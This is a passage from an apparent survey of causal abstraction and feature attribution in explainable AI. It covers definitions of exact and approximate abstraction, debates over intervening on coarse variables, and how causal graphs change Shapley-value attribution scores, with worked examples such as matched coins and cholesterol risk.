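Rubenstein and colleagues place two further requirements on ω. Every coarse intervention must correspond to at least one allowed low-level intervention. The map must also preserve order, meaning that if one intervention sets everything another sets and possibly more, the same must hold for their coarse versions. They show why order matters with an example of two variables that always sum to 0. Setting one of them to 0 lets the sum vary. Without the order requirement, ω could map the absence of any low-level intervention to a coarse intervention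 that holds the sum at 0, and map setting the variable to 0 to no coarse intervention.

Their theorem on averages shows that whether a transformation is exact depends on which interventions are allowed. In a linear model with n causes and m effects, replacing the causes and the effects with their averages is an exact transformation if each cause has the same total influence a, summed over all effects. The average effect then equals an/m times the average cause, plus noise. A model with the single effect x₁ + x₂ meets this condition, but one with 2x₁ + x₂ does not, because x₁ has twice the influence of x₂. The theorem also assumes that every intervention on the causes sets all of them. Setting only one leaves their average free to vary, so it does not correspond to setting the average to any value.

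### Stricter definitions

Beckers and Halpern argue in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) that exact transformations can connect models that differ in important ways, partly because the definition compares probabilities, which may agree by accident. Suppose that raising x₁ makes the output equal to a coin toss, and raising x₂ makes it equal to the opposite of the toss. If the coin is fair, the output is 1 with probability 0.5 in both cases, so the two interventions look equivalent. If the coin gives 1 with probability 0.8, the output is 1 with probability 0.8 under the first intervention and 0.2 under the second. The user also chooses ω separately from τ, and a convenient choice can hide differences between the interventions.

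Their sequence of definitions closes these gaps one at a time.

| Definition | Added requirement |
|---|---|
| Uniform transformation | The models agree for every distribution of the noise |
| Abstraction | τ determines ω |
| Strong abstraction | The coarse model allows every intervention on its own variables |
| Constructive abstraction | Each coarse variable summarises its own separate group of low-level variables |

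ω is derived from τ by applying τ to every low-level state compatible with a low-level intervention. If the results are exactly the states compatible with some coarse intervention, ω maps the low-level intervention to that coarse one. Otherwise the low-level intervention has no coarse counterpart. In one of Beckers and Halpern's examples, a coarse model of an election records only the number of yes votes in each of three groups of 33 voters. Forcing one person to vote yes leaves their group's total anywhere from 1 to 33. A coarse intervention would either fix that total at one value or leave it free to range from 0 to 33, so ω is undefined for this intervention.

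Strong abstraction can be too strict a requirement, because some interventions on coarse variables may make no sense. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, ask what it would mean to change the temperature of an ideal gas while keeping its pressure and volume constant. Constructive abstraction suits cases such as the Pacific climate data from the previous section, where one coarse variable summarises all the wind measurements and another summarises all the sea temperatures. It also suits an image classifier whose concepts depend on separate regions of the image. It does not suit two concepts that depend on the same pixels, such as the shape and brightness of one object, unless someone combines them into a single variable.

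### Measuring the error

Few coarse models of real systems are exact. The wind and temperature model and the ideal gas law are both only approximately correct. Beckers and colleagues therefore measure the distance between the results of the two routes and take the worst case over the allowed interventions. In *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026) call the discrepancy abstraction error and note that other work averages it over interventions.

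The best coarse model depends on how we measure error. For f = 2x₁ + x₂, a coarse model must predict one output for Z = 1, although the true output is 2 if x₁ was raised and 1 if x₂ was. Predicting 1.5 minimises the worst error, at 0.5. If people raise x₁ 80% of the time and x₂ otherwise, predicting 2 minimises the average absolute error, at 0.2, and predicting 1.8 minimises the average squared error.

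Researchers usually estimate the average by sampling. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) describes two procedures. One starts from a coarse intervention and samples a low-level state that τ maps to the chosen value. The other samples a low-level intervention and uses τ to find the corresponding coarse intervention. Both need a distribution over low-level states, so the measured error depends partly on that distribution.

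The same issue arises with noise. Felekis and colleagues point out that an exact transformation has to hold for only one noise distribution, while a uniform transformation has to hold for all of them, which no finite dataset can establish. As a compromise, they propose that the coarse model must work for every distribution within a chosen distance of the one estimated from data.

### The abstract invariance condition

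Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, start with a low-level model and a grouping of its variables and values, and ask whether any suitable coarse model exists. Most definitions instead start with two finished models and test whether one is an abstraction of the other. Their abstract invariance condition requires that if τ maps two low-level states to the same coarse state, the model's equations turn both into the same coarse results for every value of the noise. A coarse model that matches all the observational, interventional and counterfactual distributions exists if and only if the low-level model, or an equivalent one, meets this condition.

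They apply the condition to a simplified cholesterol model in which HDL and LDL are each 0 or 1. The probability of heart disease is 0.9 if LDL is 1 and HDL is 0, and 0.1 otherwise. The sum HDL + LDL fails the condition, because a total of 1 can mean a risk of 0.9 or 0.1. The difference LDL − HDL meets it, because the only value that arises in two ways is 0, when both are 0 or both are 1, and the risk is 0.1 in either case. The condition does not require the coarsest grouping. The difference keeps the values −1 and 0 separate even though both carry a risk of 0.1, whereas the causal partition of the previous section would merge them.

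Meeting the condition doesn't remove confounding. In another of Xia and Bareinboim's examples, a treatment counts as complete only if a patient takes both doses of a drug. The three ways of leaving it incomplete have the same effect on recovery, so grouping them is harmless. About 85% of patients who complete the treatment recover, but only 50% would recover if everyone had to complete it. This is because the drug works only for wealthier patients, who are also more likely to take both doses. A neural network trained on the coarse observational data could reproduce the 85% and still give the wrong effect. Xia and Bareinboim therefore also require a causal graph over the coarse variables.

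The condition fails for many groupings that people want to use. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) defines projected abstractions for cases where low-level interventions with different effects correspond to the same coarse intervention. It shows how to build such a coarse model from the low-level one, and gives a graphical test of which coarse effects can be identified from limited low-level data.

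### A common form for the definitions

*Abstraction between Structural Causal Models* (2022) reviews several competing definitions, some of them stated in category theory, the mathematics of processes and how they combine. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, use the same mathematics to bring many of these definitions into one form. They treat a model as a means of answering queries, such as how the output is distributed after an intervention. If Q_H is a coarse query and Q_L is its low-level counterpart, the models must satisfy

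$$Q_H\circ\tau_{\text{in}}=\tau_{\text{out}}\circ Q_L$$

where the circle means that the operation on the right comes first. Summarising the inputs and then answering the coarse query must give the same result as answering the detailed query and then summarising the outputs. For a single function whose output needs no summary, this is the condition g(τ(x)) = f(x).

Lorenz and Tull distinguish two ways of matching the queries. An upward abstraction starts from concrete low-level interventions, such as setting x₁ to 1 and x₂ to 0, and maps each to the coarse intervention it carries out. A downward abstraction starts from a general coarse query, such as the effect of setting Z to an unspecified value, and maps it to the effect of setting x₁ and x₂ together. They argue that constructive abstraction is fundamentally downward, although researchers usually present it as upward.

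Lorenz and Tull also introduce a stronger requirement, mechanism-level abstraction. Ordinary constructive abstraction compares the answers to queries about the whole model. Mechanism-level abstraction also matches each mechanism of the coarse model with a specific arrangement of low-level mechanisms. This matters for explanations that claim to describe how a network computes its output as well as what the output is. They leave open how often typical abstractions meet the requirement. Their framework makes definitions easier to compare, but ambiguity remains wherever the equation fails.

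Violations are easier to find in a trained network than in the climate, because the low-level model is fully known. Anyone with the network can look for them by running it on inputs that share a concept value.

### When the direction depends on the action

In the examples so far, ambiguity affects the size or sign of an effect. Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, show that it can also affect which variable is the cause. In their toy model, X₁ causes Y₁, with Y₁ = X₁, and Y₂ separately causes X₂, with X₂ = Y₂. The coarse variables are the averages X̄ = (X₁ + X₂)/2 and Ȳ = (Y₁ + Y₂)/2.

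| Action | Change in X̄ | Change in Ȳ |
|---|---|---|
| Raise X₁ by 2 | +1 | +1 |
| Raise Y₁ by 2 | 0 | +1 |
| Raise X₂ by 2 | +1 | 0 |
| Raise Y₂ by 2 | +1 | +1 |

A person who can act only on X₁ and Y₁ finds that changing the coarse variable X̄ changes the coarse variable Ȳ but not the reverse, and concludes that X̄ causes Ȳ. A person who can act only on X₂ and Y₂ concludes that Ȳ causes X̄. Both describe their experiments correctly. Janzing and Garrido Mejia infer that the causal direction between coarse variables depends on the available actions as well as on the system.

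One proposal is to start with a set of elementary actions and define causation in terms of them. X causes Y if every elementary action either changes X and preserves the relation between X and Y, or preserves X and changes the relation. In one example, the two variables are the total amount of food that a group of rabbits eats and the amount per rabbit. When food is plentiful, adding rabbits changes only the total, while giving them an appetiser changes both amounts, so the amount per rabbit causes the total. When food is short, adding rabbits changes only the amount per rabbit, while providing more food changes both, so the total causes the amount per rabbit.

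A critic could reply that the arrows between X₁ and Y₁ and between Y₂ and X₂ never change, and that the averages just summarize them poorly. The proposal does not refute this. It is more useful where nobody has a more detailed model, as with many economic quantities, but then there must be an independent reason to call some actions elementary.

A classifier's input causes its output, but the causal direction between two concepts can be unclear. Janzing and Garrido Mejia imagine a photograph of a dog snapping at a sausage. The real sausage may be the reason the dog is there, but editing the sausage out of the photograph leaves the dog's pixels unchanged. A causal arrow from sausage to dog therefore makes sense for interventions on the scene but not for edits to the photograph.

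### Whether anyone can intervene on a whole

Some philosophers doubt that an intervention on a coarse variable is possible even when all its realisations have the same effect. Their argument starts from an asymmetry that Chalupka and colleagues also describe. Fixing the exact firing times of every neuron determines whether a 30 Hz rhythm is present, so the rhythm can't change unless the firing times do. But producing the rhythm may not determine the firing times.

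In Woodward's account of causation, an intervention must affect the outcome only through the variable it sets. The philosopher Michael Baumgartner argued in 2009 that this requirement creates a problem for variables that can't be changed without changing the finer details they depend on. Adding a bar to an image, for example, changes pixels, and those pixels affect the classifier's output. If a causal graph has one arrow from the bar to the output and another from the pixels to the output, the change also reaches the output by a path that avoids the bar. Nothing then counts as an intervention on the bar, so the bar can't be a cause. Baumgartner was mainly arguing against the view that mental states cause behaviour without being identical to the brain states they depend on.

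Woodward replied in 2015 that researchers control for other causes because those causes could vary while the variable under study stays the same, or the reverse. It makes no sense to hold the pixels fixed while adding a bar. His test, independent fixability, requires that every variable in a graph can take each of its values in combination with any values of the others. HDL and LDL pass this test, but a graph that also includes total cholesterol fails. The hours a person spends on work, exercise, sleep and everything else also fail, because the four must add up to 24. Janzing and Garrido Mejia use these hours as an example of constrained variables. Woodward's revised definition allows an intervention on a whole to change its parts, but still forbids the intervention from affecting the outcome by other routes, such as darkening the picture while adding the bar.

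Baumgartner objected that the revision makes coarse causes untestable. The bar might cause the output, or the pixels alone might cause it while the bar merely accompanies them. Every experiment that changes the bar also changes pixels, so no result can distinguish these hypotheses. The objection is serious for anyone who claims that the bar has a causal power of its own. It matters less for explaining a classifier, because both hypotheses predict the same output for every edit. The formal definitions of abstraction also avoid the problem by placing the bar and the pixels in separate models connected by τ, so the two never appear as rival causes in one graph.

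Woodward's reply does not resolve the cholesterol example, however. The revised definition allows a diet to change HDL and LDL when it changes total cholesterol, but the resulting risk can still be 10% or 80%. In earlier work, Woodward had required a coarse variable in such cases to have the same effect however its parts realise it. This is the condition on f from the start of this section, so the philosophical and mathematical accounts agree on when a coarse effect has a definite size.

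### Ways to remove the ambiguity

If a concept fails the condition, a researcher can restrict the interventions, fix a distribution over the ways of carrying them out, or refine the variable. The results for f = 2x₁ + x₂ and Z = 1 are as follows.

| Approach | Example | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the interventions | Raise only x₁ | 2 |
| Fix a distribution | Raise x₁ 80% of the time and x₂ otherwise | 1.8 on average |
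| Refine the variable | Treat (1, 0) and (0, 1) as different values | 2 for one value, 1 for the other |

Restricting the interventions is reasonable when people have only a few options. A hospital that prescribes one diet needs to know what that diet does, though the answer applies only to that diet. Similarly, if an image editor always draws the same black row, the effect of that row is well defined, but a black row elsewhere in the image may have a different effect.

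A distribution over the ways to carry out an intervention gives it a definite average effect, even when those ways have different effects. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) requires modellers to state this distribution, which it calls an intervention kernel. For total cholesterol, a kernel limited to diets with comparable effects on LDL and HDL gives a lower abstraction error than one that allows any diet. But the average can hide large differences. An equal mixture of the two interventions in Spirtes and Scheines's example gives a 45% risk of heart disease, close to the population's 48%, although one intervention is very harmful and the other very beneficial.

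Choosing the distribution is particularly difficult for images. If one row of a ten-by-ten black-and-white image must be black, the other 90 pixels can form 2⁹⁰ patterns, and almost all of them look like random noise. An average that weights them equally would measure how the classifier responds to noise with a bar in it. Sampling from real photographs that contain bars avoids this, but brings in other features that tend to occur with bars. If those photographs are also darker, the average will include the effect of darkness as well as the effect of the bar.

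Refining the variable addresses the cause of the ambiguity. Researchers can split a value, for example by replacing total cholesterol with separate measurements of HDL and LDL, or they can choose a different summary. *Structural causal models for macro-variables in time-series* (2018) chooses a different summary for one series of measurements that influences another over time. Given a weighted sum of the effects, it derives weights for the causes so that the result does not depend on how researchers change the individual measurements. For f = 2x₁ + x₂, the same idea replaces the count x₁ + x₂ with 2x₁ + x₂, which is the output itself.

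As the previous section explained, grouping a classifier's inputs by their effects leads back to the output classes. Refining a concept by splitting it until all its realisations have the same effect raises a similar problem, because it may leave groups that nobody recognises. For example, "grey hair" could become "grey hair of the kinds that add four years to the predicted age", which is well defined but explains little. A researcher who wants to keep the familiar concept has to specify how the intervention changes it or report a range of effects.

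## How the order of the graph changes attribution scores

Interventions are ambiguous for a model's own inputs as well as for concepts. This affects Shapley values because they depend on how the user defines an input's absence. If income affects savings in the world, for example, the user must decide whether setting income also changes savings. The scores depend on that decision, and often on the direction of the arrow between income and savings in the causal graph.

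### Two equal coins

The first section used two fair coins, X₁ and X₂, that always match. Suppose the model now returns f(x₁, x₂) = x₂. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so the two scores must sum to the difference, 0.5.

The expected output is 0.5 with no inputs set and 1 with X₂ set to 1, whether or not X₁ is also set. Only v({1}), the expected output when X₁ alone is set to 1, is open to dispute. X₁ adds v({1}) − 0.5 if it is set before X₂ and nothing if it is set after. Its Shapley value is the average of these two contributions, (v({1}) − 0.5)/2, and X₂ receives the rest of the total increase of 0.5.

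There are three common value functions. Here x_S stands for the observed values of the inputs in S, and X with a barred S for the remaining inputs:

$$\begin{aligned}
v_{\text{marginal}}(S)&=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\big]\\
v_{\text{conditional}}(S)&=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big]\\
v_{\text{causal}}(S)&=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\big]
\end{aligned}$$

The first section called the marginal version "interventional". As before, the scores are (0, 0.5) in the marginal version and (0.25, 0.25) in the conditional one, with the ignored coin listed first.

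The causal version sets X₁ in the world and lets the change affect whatever X₁ causes. If X₁ causes X₂, then X₂ also becomes 1 and the scores are (0.25, 0.25). If X₂ causes X₁, then X₂ remains a fair coin flip and the scores return to (0, 0.5). Heskes, Claassen and colleagues introduced this version in *Causal Shapley Values* (2020). They called it "causal" because other researchers already used "interventional" for the marginal version, which intervenes only on the numbers passed to the function.

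In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) keep the conditional value function but average only over orderings in which known causes come before their effects. If X₁ causes X₂, the only such ordering has X₁ first, so X₁ adds 0.5 and X₂ adds nothing.

| Scores for (X₁, X₂) | X₁ causes X₂ | X₂ causes X₁ | A common cause sets both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |
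| Conditional | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| Causal | (0.25, 0.25) | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| Asymmetric | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.25) |

Every column has the same model and observed data, so more observations of the coins would not help to choose between the columns.

Heskes and colleagues derive the same pattern for a linear model f = βx₂, where both inputs have mean zero and the expected value of X₂ given X₁ = x₁ is αx₁. Depending on the method and the graph, X₁ receives a score of 0, ½αβx₁ or αβx₁. They also split each score into a direct part, from changing the input itself, and an indirect part, from the resulting change in the inputs not yet set. In the coin example, when X₁ causes X₂, both inputs receive 0.25, but X₁'s score is entirely indirect and X₂'s is entirely direct.

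### Evidence that runs against the arrows

Conditional scores measure the information an input carries, including the information an effect carries about its causes. Ma and Tourani (2020), in *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation*, give an example with three independent causes, A, B and C. Their sum plus noise determines a target T, and their sum plus separate noise determines another variable, S. Changing S would not affect T. But when they divide the share of T's variance that a linear regression explains among the four inputs, S scores about 0.26 and each cause only 0.16, even though adding S to a regression that already includes A, B and C explains no more of the variance.

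The sign of a score can also change. Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020), in *Shapley Flow*, trained a model to predict survival from health survey data and explained its prediction for a 40-year-old relative to a 35-year-old. Age raised the predicted risk by 0.10 in the marginal version but lowered it by 0.26 in the conditional one, because the person's magnesium level was typical of someone older than 40. When magnesium was added before age, the conditional version estimated the risk for an older person, so adding the true age lowered the estimate.

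### Putting causes first

Asymmetric Shapley values keep three of Shapley's four axioms and drop symmetry, which requires equal scores for inputs that contribute equally. Frye and colleagues argue that symmetry is undesirable when one input completely determines another. The two then carry the same information, but a user may want to credit only the original cause.

Even with a causal graph, the user has to choose an ordering by deciding whether the explanation should favour root causes or immediate ones. Frye and colleagues call the causes-first rule distal and also describe a proximate rule, which puts effects first. If X₁ causes X₂ in the coin example, the distal rule gives X₁ a score of 0.5 and X₂ a score of 0, and the proximate rule reverses these scores.

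Heskes and colleagues object that asymmetric Shapley values can jump when someone adds an arrow that has no effect. Suppose a model takes two independent fair coins, X₁ and X₂, and returns 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. When the output is 1, each coin has a Shapley value of 0.25. Adding an arrow of zero strength from X₁ to X₂ changes neither the data nor the model, but the asymmetric values become 0 for X₁ and 0.5 for X₂. The causal Shapley values stay at 0.25 each.

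They also criticise using the conditional value function. If a common cause sets both equal coins, asymmetric values still give X₁ a score of 0.25, although changing X₁ would affect neither X₂ nor the output. Heskes and colleagues show that restricting the orderings and replacing conditioning with intervention are separate choices, which a user can combine.

### The function alone or the function and the world

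Much of the disagreement about value functions is about which system to explain. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that it is the function the model computes. They distinguish an object's true features from the numbers that someone passes to the algorithm. The two are normally equal, but a tester can type in a different income without changing anyone's income. Changing one input number leaves the others alone, whatever the causal relations between the true features, so they conclude that the marginal value function is correct and requires no graph of the world.

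They argue against the conditional version mainly because it gives a non-zero score to an input the function never uses. This is consistent with Shapley's null player axiom, which applies to v, not f. Under the conditional version, learning X₁ changes v, so X₁ is not a null player even though f does not use it.

Heskes and colleagues want to explain a model's function together with the real-world process that produces its inputs. They trained a model to predict daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., and compared two days in 2012 with temperatures of about 13 degrees. The model predicted 6,117 rentals for 10 October and 6,241 for 3 December. Marginal values gave similar explanations for both predictions, crediting mostly temperature. But 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December, and people usually explain an event by comparing it with what is normal. Causal values credited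 both season and temperature, and gave different explanations for the two days. Heskes and colleagues cite psychological theories to support their preference for causal values, but acknowledge that it still needs user studies.

Both approaches have drawbacks. Marginal values require the model's output on combinations of inputs that may never occur. Frye and colleagues give the example of a census record that combines "never married" with "husband". A model's output on such a record may have little to do with its behaviour on real people. Causal values avoid many of these combinations, but they make the explanation depend on the graph. The same code could receive different scores in two cities because the weather follows the seasons differently, and any mistake in the graph would carry over into the explanation.

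The two approaches suit different questions, which is especially clear in cases of discrimination. Suppose a lender's model uses occupation, which sex influences, but not sex itself. The marginal score for sex is zero, which is the right answer for an auditor checking whether the code uses the applicant's sex. But if an applicant wants to know whether her sex affected the decision, she needs a score that includes the path through occupation.

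Frye and colleagues found a large difference of this kind in a neural network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. Sex had a relatively small Shapley value, but when age, sex, native country and race came before the other eight features, sex had the largest score, equivalent to about 3 percentage points of the model's accuracy. Because this method uses conditional values, its causal interpretation also depends on there being no hidden common causes.

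### Scores for arrows

Wang and colleagues avoid choosing between the two systems by assigning credit to the arrows of the graph. In their method, Shapley Flow, each arrow passes a variable's old value, taken from a reference case, to the next variable until the method activates that arrow, and then it passes the new value. The method activates arrows along paths from the root causes to the output, credits each change in the output to every arrow on the path, and averages the credit over the possible orders.

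If X₁ causes X₂ in the coin example, the average credits are 0.5 for the arrow from X₁ to X₂, 0.5 for the arrow from X₂ to the output, and 0 for the arrow from X₁ to the output. A user can draw a boundary around the part of the graph they want to explain. A boundary around the function alone cuts the two arrows into the output, so X₁ receives 0 and X₂ receives 0.5, which are the marginal scores. A boundary that also includes X₂ cuts both arrows out of X₁, so X₁ receives 0.5, as in the asymmetric version. An added axiom, boundary consistency, requires an arrow to have the same credit for every boundary that cuts it.

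Wang and colleagues compared the methods on linear models, where they could calculate the true direct and indirect effects. On the survival data, marginal values had no error for direct effects but an average error of 0.8 for indirect ones. Asymmetric values had errors of 1.5 for direct effects and 0.6 for indirect ones, and Shapley Flow had no error for either. These differences follow partly from how the methods are defined, because a method that gives each input one number cannot match both effects when they differ. Shapley Flow requires a complete causal graph, and Wang and colleagues describe the one they drew for the survival data as an oversimplification.

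In *Explaining Algorithmic Fairness Through Fairness-Aware Causal Path Decomposition*, Pan, Cui and colleagues (2021) assign credit to whole paths to explain why a model treats two groups differently. Their method accepts graphs in which the direction of some arrows is unknown.

### When data determine the scores

A causal value function is useful only if someone can calculate it. Heskes and colleagues ask the user for a partial order, such as season before weather. For variables without an order between them, the user must also say whether they are related through a common cause or by influencing one another. With a full graph and no hidden common causes, the distribution of the inputs that nobody sets is a product over those inputs:

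$$P\big(X_{\bar S}\mid do(X_S=x_S)\big)=\prod_{j\notin S}P\big(X_j\mid \text{direct causes of }X_j\big)$$

Any direct cause in S has its observed value. Every factor on the right is an ordinary conditional probability, which researchers can estimate from data.

Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, proposed do-Shapley values, which use v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)]. If Y is the model's output, these are the causal Shapley values above. But Y can also be a real outcome, and the scores may then be very different. Suppose half of all patients have a disease that always causes a fever, nothing else causes a fever, and a model predicts the disease from the fever. For a patient with a fever, the fever receives a score of 0.5 for the model's output. It receives a score of 0 for the disease itself, because giving someone a fever does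 not give them the disease.

Hidden common causes can make the scores unidentifiable, meaning that the data do not determine them. Suppose X₁ influences X₂ in the coin example, but an unmeasured variable may influence both. The coins still always match. In half of the cases, X₁ would have been 1 anyway, and X₂ is also 1. In the other half, the data do not show what X₂ would be if someone set X₁ to 1. The value of v({1}) can therefore be anywhere from 0.5 to 1, and the score of X₁ anywhere from 0 to 0.25.

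In *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025) assume that the graph is known, the effects are identifiable and every combination of values has a non-zero probability. The equal coins violate the last assumption because (1, 0) never occurs. Anyone with the model can still calculate f(1, 0), but no observation shows what the real outcome would be.

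Under these assumptions, Parafita and colleagues make the calculation more practical by training one structural causal model on the data and simulating all the interventions in it. Earlier methods derived a separate formula for each set of inputs, and sometimes had to train separate models to estimate the formula's terms. The single model's trained equations may differ from the true ones, but every identifiable effect will be correct if the model has the right graph and reproduces the observed distribution exactly.

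Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026), in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, prove that do-Shapley values are identifiable, without assumptions about the form of the equations, if and only if the effect of intervening on each variable alone is identifiable. Testing identifiability with 20 variables therefore takes 20 checks instead of as many as a million.

The order of the graph also reduces the number of interventions to evaluate. In a chain of ten variables leading to an outcome, setting several variables has the same effect as setting only the last of them, because the last one blocks the influence of the others. The 1,023 non-empty sets of variables therefore have only ten different values. A new algorithm finds all such groups of equivalent sets and calculates the scores exactly. On 156 tabular datasets, there were often far fewer groups than sets. Once new estimators could evaluate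 every group, their error fell to rounding error, while standard estimators were still inexact with twice as many evaluations.

These tests measure the accuracy of the calculation, not of the graph. Witter and colleagues learned the graphs from data with an algorithm that can leave the direction of some arrows undecided, then used a simple procedure to assign the missing directions. The coin example shows that reversing one such arrow can change a score from 0.25 to 0. Witter and colleagues leave sensitivity to errors in the graph for future work.

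Another response is to try several graphs. Banerjee, Paul and colleagues (2022), in *Socioeconomic disparities and COVID-19*, used causal Shapley values to explain a model of infection rates in US counties. They shuffled the order of their groups of variables 20 times. The scores of the three most important variables (the non-white share of the population, population density and average commute) changed little, but those of less important variables changed a lot. Scores that stay similar across orderings are less likely to depend on the chosen order, but they could still be wrong if every ordering omits a common cause.

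### What each variable adds

All the scores so far credit a variable for its value, even if it only passes on what it received. In *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2021) measure what each variable adds. In one of their examples, a delay to train A delays train B, which delays train C. Making B punctual would remove all the delay that reaches C through B, including the part that began with A. B's intrinsic contribution is only the delay that B adds.

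To calculate it, Janzing and colleagues substitute the causal model's equations into one another until the target depends only on the noise terms, one for each variable. They then use the Shapley value to divide the target's uncertainty, such as its variance, among these terms. If X₁ causes X₂ in the coin example, X₂ has no noise of its own, so X₁ accounts for all of the output's variance (0.25). If the arrow is reversed, X₂ accounts for all of it. Unlike the earlier scores, which explain a single output, these explain variation across many cases.

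The noise terms may be impossible to observe or control, so Janzing and colleagues also describe an intervention on the variables themselves. The intervention keeps a variable's dependence on its causes but replaces its noise with a random draw from the same distribution. This leaves the distribution of the observed data unchanged.

Intrinsic contributions depend on the model's equations as well as its graph. Suppose X and Y are independent fair coins in a graph with an arrow from X to Y. If the equation for Y returns only Y's own noise, X contributes nothing. If it returns 1 when X and the noise differ and 0 otherwise, X and the noise each contribute half of Y's variance. Both equations produce the same data, and Y remains a fair coin under both when X is set to a fixed value.

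The scores also depend on how detailed the graph is. If X₁ is missing, X₂ receives the credit that X₁ would have received. Inserting an exact copy of X₁ between X₁ and X₂ doesn't change these scores, because the copy adds no noise, but it does change causal Shapley values. Setting any of the three variables to 1 makes the output 1, so the three share the credit equally and the score of X₁ falls from 1/4 to 1/6.

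### Grouping inputs into one player

Grouping inputs can change the scores even without a causal graph. Let f = x₁·x₂·x₃, with an input of (1, 1, 1) and a baseline of 0 for absent inputs. The output is 1 only when all three inputs are present, so whichever joins last adds 1. Each input is last in a third of the orderings and scores 1/3, which gives x₁ and x₂ a combined score of 2/3. If x₁ and x₂ instead form one player, that player and x₃ are each last in half of the orderings, so the group scores 1/2.

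The difference comes from how the Shapley value divides interactions. Any game is a sum of terms, one for each set of players, that count only when the whole set is present. The Shapley value divides each term equally among the players in its set. If a term requires k members of a group and m other players, the group receives the following shares:

$$\text{separate players: }\frac{k}{k+m}\qquad\text{one player: }\frac{1}{1+m}$$

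The group's share is the same whether its members are treated as separate players or as one if the term involves only one member of the group or no outsiders. Otherwise, it is larger when they are treated separately.

A concept made of many pixels can get a different score when it is treated as one player than when its pixels are scored separately and added up. Suppose a model returns 1 if all ten pixels in a certain row and one other pixel are black. With a white image as the baseline, the scores of the row's pixels add up to 10/11, but the row as one player scores 1/2. If the row had twenty pixels, their total would rise to 20/21, and the row as one player would still score 1/2. Adding up pixel scores can therefore make a row seem more important just because the image has a higher resolution.

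Both divisions are valid, because the axioms apply to whichever players the user chooses. The Owen value is a compromise that uses only orderings in which the members of a group join consecutively. It gives x₁ and x₂ 1/4 each and x₃ 1/2, so the group's total matches its score as one player. Wang and colleagues show that Shapley Flow produces Owen values when the graph is a tree. A user can also report the interaction separately. Witter and colleagues extend their method to scores for sets of inputs, which in their most detailed form would assign the whole output of 1 to the set of all three inputs.

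### A whole beside its parts

Adding a concept as another player while keeping all the inputs creates sets of players that correspond to impossible combinations of values. Let Z = x₁·x₂, which is 1 only when both inputs are 1, and let the players be Z, x₁, x₂ and x₃. The Shapley value needs an output for every set of players, including those that contain Z and x₁ but not x₂, which would require Z to be 1 while x₂ is 0. It also needs an output for sets that contain x₁ and x₂ but not Z, which would require Z to be 0 while x₁ and x₂ are both 1.

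Leaving out the contradictory sets does not help, because each of the 24 orderings passes through at least one, so none can be carried out. Just before the last of Z, x₁ and x₂ is added, the set contains the other two. These are either Z and one part, or both parts without Z, and both combinations are contradictory.

A user could avoid the contradiction with a new rule, under which adding Z sets both of its parts to 1 and leaving Z out has no effect. The scores would then be 1/4 for Z, 1/12 each for x₁ and x₂, and 7/12 for x₃. The score for x₃ was 1/3 when all inputs were separate and 1/2 when x₁ and x₂ formed a group. It is higher here, although the function is the same, because Z adds a second way to set x₁ and x₂ to 1.

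The equal coins do not have this problem because someone could turn one over without touching the other. The combination (1, 0) is therefore possible, even though the coins always match in the data. This means that the coins, unlike a whole and its parts, pass Woodward's test of independent fixability.

Pulse pressure is the difference between systolic and diastolic blood pressure, and Wang and colleagues' graph for their survival data represents this definition with causal arrows. The model takes all three values as inputs, so a tester can enter pressures of 120 and 80 with a pulse pressure of 60 and record the output. This is a legitimate test of the function, but no patient could have these values, because 120 minus 80 is 40. The result therefore cannot describe the effect of an intervention on a patient.

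Some higher-level properties can also be added as players. *Order-sensitive Shapley Values for Evaluating Conceptual Soundness of NLP Models* (Lu and Datta, 2022) uses one player for each word and another for its position. This works because the paper assumes that any words can appear in any order, so every set of players describes a possible sequence, even if it isn't grammatical. Lu and Datta trained networks on three tasks: detecting a repeated symbol at the start of a sequence, in adjacent positions, or anywhere. For sequences that began with a repeated symbol, ordinary Shapley values were identical across the three tasks. The values for the position players showed that order mattered for the first two tasks but not for the third.

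A concept that consists of other inputs can replace them as a player, but only if the user specifies what adding it does. If the concept is a group of pixels, adding it restores their observed values. But "a bar somewhere in the image" can be added in different ways, just as it can be set in different ways, so the value function v also needs a distribution over those ways.

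## Concepts as causes of the input

An instruction such as "add grey hair" leaves open which pixels should change. One way to close the gap is to model how images come about. In the graph Z → X → Ŷ, the concepts Z cause the raw input X, and the trained model turns X into its output Ŷ. Concepts never determine every pixel, so the first arrow also needs leftover factors, written W. For a portrait, Z might contain hair colour and glasses, while W contains the background, the pose and the lighting. A generator α combines the two:

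$$x=\alpha(z,w),\qquad \hat y=f(x)$$

To measure the effect of grey hair on one portrait, a researcher infers w from the image, changes the hair colour in z, generates a new image with the same w, and compares the model's outputs for the two images. Averaging the differences over many portraits gives the effect in a population. Anyone with the model can compute f, so the hard part is α. Researchers have trained networks to approximate it, paid people to rewrite inputs by hand, and created artificial datasets whose generator they know.

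### The causal concept effect

In 2019, Goyal and colleagues defined the causal concept effect (CaCE) of a concept Z that is either present or absent, for images produced by a process g:

$$\text{CaCE}(Z,f)=\mathbb{E}_g\big[f(X)\mid do(Z=1)\big]-\mathbb{E}_g\big[f(X)\mid do(Z=0)\big]$$

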